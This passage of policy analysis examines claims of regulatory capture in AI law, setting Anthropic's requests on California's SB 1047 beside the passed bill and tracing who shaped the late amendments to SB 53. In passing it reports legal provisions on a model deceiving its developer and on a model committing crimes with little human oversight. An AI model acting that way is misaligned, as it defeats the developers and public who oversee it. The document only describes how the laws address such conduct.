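Rules can keep competitors out even when they do some good. The blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. The requirement that new drugs be safe and effective protects patients, but large, established drug companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but the cost of the reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. So a rule that burdens small firms more than large ones isn't necessarily a bad rule, and the large firms didn't necessarily ask for it.

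In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fears about AI.

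Amodei answered a week later in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies below its revenue threshold from its main requirements, and said that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts startups. It is less useful against Sacks's complaint about state laws in general, since other bills might not exempt startups. Rules like SB 53 might also burden a challenger that has just grown past the threshold. Anthropic said it had proposed an early version of the exemption to show that it wasn't shutting anyone out, but this was also a claim to some influence over the text. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the administration he advised opposed state AI laws. Wei and colleagues warn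 that companies sometimes make accusations of capture because it suits them, and the same could be true of officials.

OpenAI gave critics a better example in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, because newcomers can't start without permission. Leach records that Altman also said in this testimony that new laws shouldn't stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted to make the proposal easier to accept. By 2025 OpenAI was asking California not to add requirements of its own. That request fits a company that wants weaker state rules better than one that sees those rules as protection from rivals.

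Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those interviewees were sceptical. One said that the developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had nothing to protect. That is no longer true of all of them, since some now have revenue far above SB 53's threshold. The other made a more durable point, that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. If a safety framework costs a few million dollars to write and follow, it won't deter a company that can pay for the training, though a requirement that delayed a release by months might. The state bills of 2026 give a better chance to see which companies gain from regulation.

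Others use the risk of capture to argue against AI-specific regulation altogether. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technology, so they turn to the dominant firms for guidance, and the resulting rules entrench those firms. He would mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. The past overreactions he describes, to printing, comics and video games, are a good reason for caution about new rules. But general law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and the AI laws discussed here address harms that might be too large for any court to compensate.

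In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues against a central government regulator for AI. Like Anderljung and colleagues, he thinks firms can easily capture a regulator that knows less than they do, and he adds that constant contact can cause this without any corruption. But he thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he worries as much about lobbying by other groups. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Ball wants elected legislators to settle these conflicts in the open.

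Ball proposes that several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, compete to certify AI developers in place of a central regulator. Companies that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The risk is that companies would pick the most lenient certifier, which would push certifiers to lower their standards. Ball includes safeguards against this, but his plan still gives companies more choice over their overseer than they would have under a public regulator.

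Ball's argument applies less to a law like SB 53, which creates no dedicated AI regulator, than to SB 1047, which would have created a Frontier Model Division. Anthropic criticised the proposed division as lacking experience with frontier models, and someone who feared capture could have opposed it for nearly the same reason. Removing a regulator from a bill could therefore be a precaution against capture or a way of weakening the bill.

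### Where the three views part

People who hold these views can agree on what a company asked for and still interpret it differently. Their disagreements come down to a few questions, most of which need the record of a particular law:

- **What did the change do to the protection?** Expert advice should leave the purpose of a duty intact, while dilution would remove the duty or the means of enforcing it. Companies that want entry barriers should leave the duty alone or ask for more. SB 1047 is the best place to start, because Anthropic's list of requests is public.
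- **Who else wanted it?** This matters most for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, where governors had strong views of their own.
- **Does the procedure make a difference?** If companies win mainly through private access, then open drafting under independent chairs should limit them. If they win because they know more, it may not.
- **Which companies pay?** The entry-barrier charge requires a cost that a leading developer can bear and a rival can't, as well as some sign that the leading developer wanted it. An exemption for small firms weakens the charge, but it doesn't protect rivals just above the line.
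- **What does a company write when it has no bill to react to?** A request to amend a bill shows only what a company would change in someone else's text. A complete proposal also shows which duties and powers it chose to leave out.
- **Could lawmakers have checked?** If they can get the same knowledge from universities, government testers or public comments, the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), they have less reason to defer to the companies. If they can't, even an honest company would have a lot of influence over the text.

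## Did lawmakers give the companies what they asked for? California's SB 1047

Anthropic asked for fifteen changes to SB 1047 in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July 2024. It centred its proposal on six of them and called the other nine minor. The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, and both houses had approved it by 29 August. The legislature publishes every version of a bill, so anyone can check which of the changes were made.

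### The bill in July

Lawmakers had amended SB 1047 eight times by 3 July 2024. That day's version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

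The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too.

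Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe specific tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state which results would provide "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

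The bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. From 2028 an outside auditor would also check compliance. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the new Frontier Model Division. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify their biggest customers and find out whether they meant to train a covered model. These companies and the developers would also have to publish uniform prices. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state.

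The attorney general could sue over any breach of these duties. From 2026 the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later breach. A company that spent $200 million on that computing and then forgot to send the Division a revised protocol within ten business days could in theory have owed $20 million. But a court could order a company to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

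### The fifteen requests

The table compares the requests in Anthropic's July letter with the text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). "Adopted" means the final text does essentially what the company asked, and "partly adopted" means it does only part of it. The first six rows list the main requests.

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed | Result |
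|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Developers face penalties only after harm or with an imminent threat; injunctions are possible for any breach | Partly adopted |
| 2. After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol in judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" | Quality of the protocol is one of four listed factors | Adopted |
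| 3. Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold for covered models | No Division; the Government Operations Agency updates the thresholds, but also issues guidance and binding audit rules | Partly adopted |
| 4. Drop the uniform pricing rule | No pricing rule | Adopted |
| 5. Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Checks remain | Refused |
| 6. Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Protection still covers any dangerous model, even if the employer has broken no law | Refused |
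| 7. Expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | Developers record their tests before release, not before training, but still in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them | Partly adopted |
| 8. Fix wording that might bar outside testing of an untested model | Exception for training and reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
| 9. Remove perjury and criminal penalties | A signed statement replaces the sworn certificate | Adopted |
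| 10. Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and drop the catch-all clause | Neither change to the definition | Refused |
| 11. Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, in place of filing documents with the state | Publication and a retention period, but a redacted copy and other documents go to the attorney general | Partly adopted |
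| 12. Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors need no reporting process of their own, but still may not silence or punish staff | Partly adopted |
| 13. Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum on top of the computing threshold; no 10 percent test | Partly adopted |
| 14. Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No mention of deletion or of secure storage | Partly adopted |
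| 15. Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |

That makes four requests adopted, seven partly adopted and four refused. Two of the six main requests fall in each group. Some of the marks are debatable. The final bill exempts products from its safety duties where these would strictly conflict with a federal contract, which meets a small part of the request for a military exclusion in row 10. Someone else might mark row 3 as adopted, since the Division did disappear. Under any reasonable marking, though, the result is close to Anthropic's own description of the bill as halfway between its version and the original.

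### Why the totals mislead

The count gives the pricing rule the same weight as the state's power to punish a company before anyone is hurt. That power was the first complaint in Anthropic's letter and the main reason Anthropic gave for abolishing the Division.

"Partly adopted" also oversimplifies what happened to that power. The July text allowed a penalty for any breach, but an injunction only if there was harm or an imminent threat. The final text nearly reversed this. It allowed a civil penalty only if a developer's breach caused harm or created an imminent threat, but it let the attorney general seek an injunction against any breach. Anthropic complained in its August letter that the attorney general "retains" broad authority to seek injunctions before harm, although the July text had been narrower on this point.

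Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, listed and explained the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He says the new wording on injunctions simply follows existing California law, under which courts grant them only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. If he is right, a court would seldom have issued an injunction over a paperwork failure, and the attorney general's new power was smaller than it looks.

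The legislature weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm against a company that wrote no protocol, ignored the one it had or lied about it. Under the final text, a company that never wrote a protocol risked a court order, but no civil penalty unless harm or an imminent threat followed. Anthropic's request therefore can't fully explain this concession, the largest in the bill. Other companies may have asked for it, or Wiener's staff may have wanted a rule that was easy to explain.

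Lawmakers also made an important change that was not among the fifteen requests, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Under the old standard, a developer had to be able to give assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The new standard depended on the developer's conduct rather than the result, and required the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A company whose careful tests missed a danger would find this easier to meet. Anthropic had criticised the old standard in its letter, and in its second request it took "reasonable care" for granted as the test of liability, but it never listed the replacement as a change it wanted.

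Some amendments made the bill stricter, most clearly those on annual outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, proposed audits from 2028. The final bill moved the start to January 2026 and required companies to publish redacted audit reports. It also replaced optional guidance for auditors with binding rules and introduced penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found. The oversight board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Anthropic had not asked for any of these changes, and in August it worried that the audits could bring back some of the enforcement it had objected to, because auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

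Some of the refusals also mattered more to Anthropic than others. The customer checks would have applied to companies that rent out computing, and Anthropic objected to them mainly on the grounds that they duplicated federal rules. The 72-hour deadline would have applied directly to Anthropic, and the request for 15 days came up again in the negotiations over SB 53 the following year.

### Which changes look like expertise

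Anthropic's two requests about testing are the best evidence that it was supplying knowledge. In line with the company's point about long training runs, the legislature let developers record their tests just before release, when they know what they have tested, but still required that outsiders be able to repeat the tests. The July text had required developers to assess a model before "using" it, which might have stopped them from letting outsiders test it. The exception for evaluation fixed this without taking anything away from the public.

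Anthropic's request to drop the pricing rule had little to do with safety expertise, even if dropping it was sensible in a safety bill. Anthropic said, correctly, that the rule was unrelated to catastrophic risk, and warned of unintended effects on the market. But the rule would have stopped developers from quietly offering some customers better terms, and Anthropic sells access to its models.

Narrower penalties are harder to judge, and critics of the amendments concentrated on them. In ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, Bruna de Castro e Silva of the AI governance company Saidot accused companies like Anthropic of "watering down" the rules and argued that the new bill dealt with safety only after damage had occurred. That overstates the change, because the final bill still required testing and safeguards before release, banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk,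 and let the attorney general act against an imminent threat. She is right that careless companies would have had less to fear before something went wrong, since a company that expected no harm to occur could have neglected its protocol at almost no financial risk.

### What the other companies wanted

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, six days after the amendments and the same day Anthropic wrote to the governor. In the letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that regulation of frontier models had to come from the federal government (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. If states competed with the federal government for the few people who understood the subject, he argued, everyone would end up with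 less expertise. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

Kwon didn't ask for any amendments. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, but he objected to the state running them, whatever they contained. He was probably responding to the amended version, since he mentioned the board but not the Division, which the amendments had abolished. If OpenAI's real objection was to state regulation itself, no amendment could have satisfied it. Kwon also thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with the company over several months, so OpenAI may have made specific requests in private.

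Meta gave a different reason. A week before the amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times that Meta shared Wiener's goals but worried about innovation, especially in open-source AI, according to the newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta releases its Llama models for others to download and adapt. Under the bill, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that copies of its model, including some modified ones, didn't cause critical harm, which is much harder for a company that no longer controls the copies. McKinley also called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they came.

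Google's position is less clear. Maginative, an AI news site, listed it with OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose concerns the amendments were meant to ease, but this doesn't show which clauses Google objected to.

Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, called it a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill (Ghaffary, 2024). He was speaking for himself in a short public post, so we can learn little from it about what changes xAI would have wanted.

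Four companies that train frontier models took at least three different positions on nearly the same text, and technical knowledge can't explain the split. Neither can the theory that leading companies want heavy rules as a barrier to entry. OpenAI, which had the best-known product, asked for no law from California at all, while Musk, whose company was a newer challenger, supported the bill. Most of Anthropic's fifteen requests would have made the bill lighter for everyone it covered, rather than adding stricter duties that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

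### Who else wanted the changes

In a statement quoted by ITPro, Wiener said that the amendments didn't reflect everything Anthropic had asked for, but that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed". He said the changes also addressed the concerns of many others in the industry. This is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts, because the bill's author is saying that he made changes at a company's request. But he doesn't identify those changes, and he had a reason to give Anthropic credit, since the approval of a company with a reputation for taking safety seriously would help him answer the charge that the bill was unworkable.

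Calvin's list is more specific, but he mostly credits people other than Anthropic, which he never names. He says lawmakers dropped the pricing rule after feedback from startups as well as larger companies, and dropped the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He says the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was meant to protect open-source developers. Calvin had a reason to describe the amendments this way, since a sponsor would rather appear to have listened to a broad public than to one company. The two accounts could both be true, because several groups can want the same clause removed.

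The July text had no $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and didn't say how long a developer had to keep its protocol. Anthropic asked for $10 million and five years, and the final bill has $10 million and the lifetime of the model plus five years. Two matching numbers are a little harder to attribute to coincidence than a general wish for lighter rules, though $10 million is a round figure that an open-source group could also have suggested. The legislature left out the other half of Anthropic's fine-tuning request, a threshold of 10 percent of the original model's cost. For any model that cost more than $100 million, that threshold would have been above $10 million, so it would usually have determined whether the fine-tuning was covered.

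Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed designed "to appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source communities. He continued to oppose the bill. His complaint is partly fair, because the minimum for fine-tuning protected people who adapted someone else's model but left the original developer responsible for many of the copies in circulation. That was the problem for anyone releasing a large open model.

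Members of Congress also pressured Wiener. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August. Kwon later quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. On 15 August, the day of the committee vote, she and seven other California Democrats, including Ro Khanna, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it passed the Assembly. That letter came too late to shape the amendments, but people in Sacramento already knew about the hostility behind it. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill soon afterwards.

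These Democrats may explain why Wiener needed to concede something, but not why he changed the timing of tests or the treatment of contractors, because their reported objections were to the bill's effect on the industry as a whole. Anthropic's letter is the best explanation on the public record for details like those. Several groups were pressing for similar changes to the Division and the penalties, so it is impossible to say how much Anthropic's letter added.

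Some of the overlap between the bill and the companies' wishes was there from the start. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047 as codifying commitments the largest AI companies had already made. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already voluntarily meeting the requirement to have a protocol, in some form, and Anthropic asked to keep that requirement.

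### What the concessions bought

The amendments mostly won Anthropic over. In its August letter the company told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Unlike the July letter, this one contained no formal position, and Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill. Because the legislature hadn't made all fifteen changes, the company was free to stop short of a full endorsement.

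More senators voted against SB 1047 after the concessions than before. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, then passed the amended text by 29 to 9 at the end of August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition had grown over the summer for many reasons, and the bill might have done worse without the changes. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought the amendments might make passage in the Assembly more likely, and the bill passed there by 49 votes to 15.

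Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised his objection as a concern about which models the bill covered. In his veto message he argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He disagreed that California should leave the subject to Washington, and wrote that a state law might well be justified if Congress failed to act.

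Newsom's reasons don't match what the companies had asked for. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold, which would have brought fewer models under the law, while Newsom objected that the law covered only the biggest ones. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument. If the veto message gave his real reasons, none of the fifteen changes, including the ones the legislature refused, would have prevented the veto.

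Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his only ones. Before the veto, KQED saw signs that industry pressure could prevail, and noted that he had recently signed an agreement with the chip company Nvidia. OpenAI had copied its letter to him, and prominent members of his own party had asked him for a veto. They got the outcome they wanted, but that doesn't show whether he would have signed the bill without their opposition. Senator Scott Wiener blamed no company by name, but in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

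## Who made the late changes? California's SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. At first the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. In July, after the experts Newsom had commissioned published their report, Wiener expanded it into a transparency law for the largest AI developers, and an Assembly committee made it stricter. Legislators then weakened it in two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September. Anyone could compare the changes to SB 1047 with Anthropic's public letter, but no such letter explains the late changes to SB 53, and nobody in the Capitol has taken credit for them.

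### The July version

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes the July version of the bill. That version covered any company that had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and applied to all of that company's foundation models (models trained on broad data for general use), including the smaller ones. The company had to publish a safety framework that described its tests "in specific detail" and explained how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. With each new model, it had to publish the results of its risk assessments and describe any limits it had placed on outside testers. If releasing the model posed a catastrophic risk, the company had to explain why it was releasing it anyway.

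At the hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that went further. From 2030, independent auditors would check every year whether a company had followed its framework. A company would have to tell the attorney general the first time one of its models reached a danger threshold in that framework. It would also have to notify law enforcement within 24 hours of any incident that posed an imminent threat. The committee also filled in the penalties, which Wiener's draft had left blank, and scaled them to the seriousness of the violation.

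The committee made one large concession by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Staff noted that Anthropic had recently referred to this figure, citing the company's transparency proposal, published nine days before the hearing. This is the clearest link on record between a company's proposal and the text of SB 53, and it fits Amodei's later statement that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

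### What changed by 5 September

For a second hearing on 11 September, the committee's staff wrote a new analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They listed the changes since July and said that legislators had made them "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main ones. The last row isn't on the staff's list but comes from comparing the two texts.

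| Subject | July version | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Theft of model weights | Report within 15 days | Report only if the theft causes death or injury |
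| Models covered | All of a covered company's foundation models | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Report to the attorney general | No report |

The changes came in two rounds. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published before the second, reported that the audits had been removed and that the threshold was $500 million. Both changes therefore date from 29 August, when the bill came off the suspense file. Most of the rewriting of definitions came a week later.

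A change of a few words narrowed the rule on reporting stolen weights. If thieves copied the weights of a company's newest model on 1 March and the company found out on 5 March, the July text would have given it until 20 March to tell the attorney general. Under the final law, it would not have to report the theft unless it learned that the theft had killed or injured someone.

By that point the warning is nearly useless. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone who fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The law's 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger doesn't help either, because it applies only to "critical safety incidents", and a theft doesn't become one until somebody is hurt.

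Companies had a reasonable objection to the July wording. It covered any unauthorised access to the weights, which might have included an engineer opening the wrong file, and the state would have learned little from many such reports. But legislators could have solved this by requiring a report when a theft increased risk, without waiting for an injury. New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision, required a report when an incident gave evidence of increased risk. SB 53 itself has a similar test for a model that deceives its developer, which the company must report if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. So technical advice may explain why the clause became narrower, but not why it required an injury.

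The loss of the audits matters mostly in combination with other changes. An auditor would have compared what a company did with what its framework promised, and checked that the framework was clear enough for a meaningful comparison. Without audits, as Transformer pointed out, catching a company that breaks its promises depends almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The whistleblower amendments reduced the number of insiders who could safely do so. The July text protected outside firms that helped a developer assess catastrophic risk, and their staff. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

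Employees outside the safety teams still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of the law, and under SB 53 a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework. The narrower definition matters more for contractors, and for employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law. For instance, an outside tester hired to attack a model may be the first to find that its safeguards don't work, but SB 53 doesn't protect that tester.

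The San Francisco Public Press later claimed that the law protects whistleblowers only once harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. This seems too harsh because, according to the committee's staff, a safety employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the disclosure rules, before anyone is hurt.

The $1 million cap is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million line, and much less for the leading companies. The penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, not compensation for deaths, so the Public Press's calculation that it amounts to $20,000 per life in a disaster that kills 50 people is misleading. The committee's staff called the penalty much more lenient than those in SB 1047, which is true of the amounts. But SB 1047 in its final form allowed a civil penalty only after harm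 or with an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the state fine a company that never writes a framework, even if nothing goes wrong.

The higher revenue threshold exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the full duties. But every company that passes the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must now report incidents and publish basic information about each new model. In this respect the September text covers more companies than the July version, which would have fully exempted those with revenue under $100 million.

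The change in the last row of the table has attracted less attention. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its Astra model at its own "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The July version would have given the company 15 days to tell the attorney general. The final law requires a summary of the assessment when the company releases the model, and periodic summaries to the state about risks from internal use. OpenAI announced the decision anyway, but another company could keep quiet about a model it did not plan to release.

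### Who made the edits

The California Legislature doesn't publish a record of who asked for each edit, so the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the reporter that the governor's office had taken part in talks on the amendments, along with academics, safety experts, advocates and tech companies. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener, interviewed four days after the final vote, said he couldn't recall many of the details. When the reporter asked his staff who had made individual line edits, and why, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

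The outlet also asked for the legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited a legal exemption that lets the legislature withhold such records but doesn't require it to.

An innocent explanation for some of this is that, at the end of a session, staff and legislative lawyers may merge suggestions from a dozen people into one draft, so a line can end up with no single author. Wiener also seemed unsure of the result. When the reporter asked him in November whether the law protected employees who raised concerns before any harm, he said he thought it would be "before or after". Emails would show which suggestions arrived and when, but the legislature chose not to release them.

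Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, spoke to the Public Press about the whistleblower change. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information or damage a company unfairly, and that the sponsors took these concerns seriously and looked for a balance. Gandhi had campaigned for the bill, so he had little reason to exaggerate how much the companies influenced it. He didn't name the companies or say whether they had proposed the wording.

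The best evidence for the other changes is a joint letter from TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September. The three groups thanked legislators for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks", mentioning the less detailed safety frameworks and the use of summaries in transparency reports. They still wanted 60 days to correct violations and more flexible deadlines for incident reports. They also didn't want companies to have to justify redactions, and asked legislators to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

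The groups also objected to the $500 million threshold. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with influential models. So three of the bill's main opponents opposed one of the largest changes on the staff's list of concessions to the opposition. Other opponents may have asked for the change, or someone who did not oppose the bill. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly favoured exempting smaller developers.

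The committee's list of opponents is also limited as evidence because a company can object through a trade group or in private. OpenAI, Google and Meta aren't on the list, but Transformer reported that the industry was making most of its complaints in Wiener's office rather than in public. The industry complained that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The first two complaints match several of the late changes, including the confidential treatment of internal risk assessments.

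### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance

OpenAI did put one request in writing, in a letter from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, after the July hearing and before the late amendments. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025), OpenAI proposed a form of deemed compliance, under which California would treat a developer as meeting its requirements if the developer had either signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

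Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow down American companies while Chinese rivals ignored state law. He said federal bodies could also carry out tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, meaning a well-meant law that holds up innovation.

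The signed law contains a clause that looks a little like a response to OpenAI's letter. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as an alternative way to comply. Staff discussed the clause together with incident reporting and thought it might prepare the way for a national reporting standard. The clause wasn't in the July version, so the timing fits the idea that the letter prompted it.

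But the clause grants very little of what OpenAI asked for. A designated federal rule must be at least as strict as California's and be intended to address catastrophic risk, and the state decides whether it qualifies. The EU Code can't qualify because the clause covers only federal documents. OpenAI wanted companies to be able to comply with California's law by signing a framework or agreement. A developer could then have avoided California's duty to publish a safety framework by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, although the agreement might not require it to publish anything. Signing the EU Code would have had a similar effect because, according to Transformer, it requires companies to write frameworks and model documentation but not to publish them in full.

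Some people who follow OpenAI doubted that it was trying to harmonize rules across governments. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, pointed out that the company had never laid out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. This is a guess about motive, but the letter is consistent with it. OpenAI's position has since shifted, and in 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law.

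OpenAI may have influenced more of the bill than this clause. KQED's report on the September amendments linked to a Politico article whose web address refers to "apparent input from OpenAI, others". This suggests OpenAI was involved but doesn't prove it or identify any clause. OpenAI's letter also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies are better able to bear, and less than three weeks later the revenue threshold rose fivefold. A company that wanted heavy rules as a barrier to entry would be unlikely to ask for that exemption.

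### Anthropic's 2024 requests beside the 2025 law

SB 53 matches the requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter about SB 1047 more closely than any version of SB 1047 did. The table lists the requests that still applied to SB 53 and whether the July 2025 version already met them, because a match that predates the late amendments can't show who wrote those amendments.

| Anthropic's 2024 request | SB 53 as signed | Already in the July version? |
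|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm only for missing or ignored safety plans, false statements and imminent risks | Penalties for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaking the company's own framework | Yes, in substance |
| Liability after a catastrophe that takes account of the quality of the plan | No liability clause | No |
| No new regulator | Existing offices receive reports and enforce the law | Yes |
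| An existing agency able to raise the threshold | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature | Nearly; the attorney general could redefine who was covered |
| Less precise and reproducible testing procedures | The company describes how it "approaches" testing | No; the text required specific detail |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep the original for five years | Same | Yes |
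| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | Risks from lawful federal activity don't count as catastrophic | No |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors aren't covered | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the plan | Also protects reports of substantial danger | No |

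SB 53 also never included the uniform pricing rule, the customer checks by cloud companies or the criminal penalties that Anthropic had opposed in 2024.

Anthropic's 2024 case against broad enforcement before harm depended on a liability clause, which SB 53 lacks. California adopted the lighter enforcement but not the liability that was supposed to make up for it. Published frameworks may still indirectly help injured people in court, because a judge could use them to decide what a careful developer would have done, but the bill's text doesn't provide for this.

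The main matches were already in Wiener's July draft, which had the 15 days and the five years, relied on existing offices, and let each company decide what went in its safety plan. This makes a last-minute intervention by Anthropic less likely. Anthropic may still have influenced the draft, because Wiener had read the 2024 letter, had adopted some of it in SB 1047, and had a good idea of what Anthropic would accept. After the expert report came out in June, he also wrote to several AI companies to ask for suggestions, Politico reported at the time.

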